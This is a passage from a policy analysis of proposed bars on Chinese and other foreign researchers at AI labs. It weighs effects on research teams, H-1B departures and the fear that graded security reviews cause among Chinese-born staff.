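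A bar on Chinese citizens would exclude fewer people than a broader one, but it would probably affect research teams more than the lab-wide figure of 400 suggests. Among the NeurIPS researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had a first degree from China than from the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees now have permanent status, so the bar would fall mainly on the younger ones, who face a long wait for a green card and have good offers in Beijing and Shenzhen.

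Losses from both bars could also be larger than the table shows, because some people would leave. If a researcher working at half output joins a competitor, the lab loses the remaining half and the competitor gains a researcher. If the lab dismisses an H-1B employee it can no longer use, that person normally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending this grace period, which would make departure more likely.

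Graded access harms staff in ways that a count of jobs does not capture, because the reviews weigh most heavily on those born in China. Most of the scientists who told Xie and colleagues that they felt unsafe had not been prosecuted themselves, but were afraid because they knew others had been. A lab can reduce this fear by giving everyone in a sensitive job the same review, including Americans, and by telling anyone it restricts what would restore their access.
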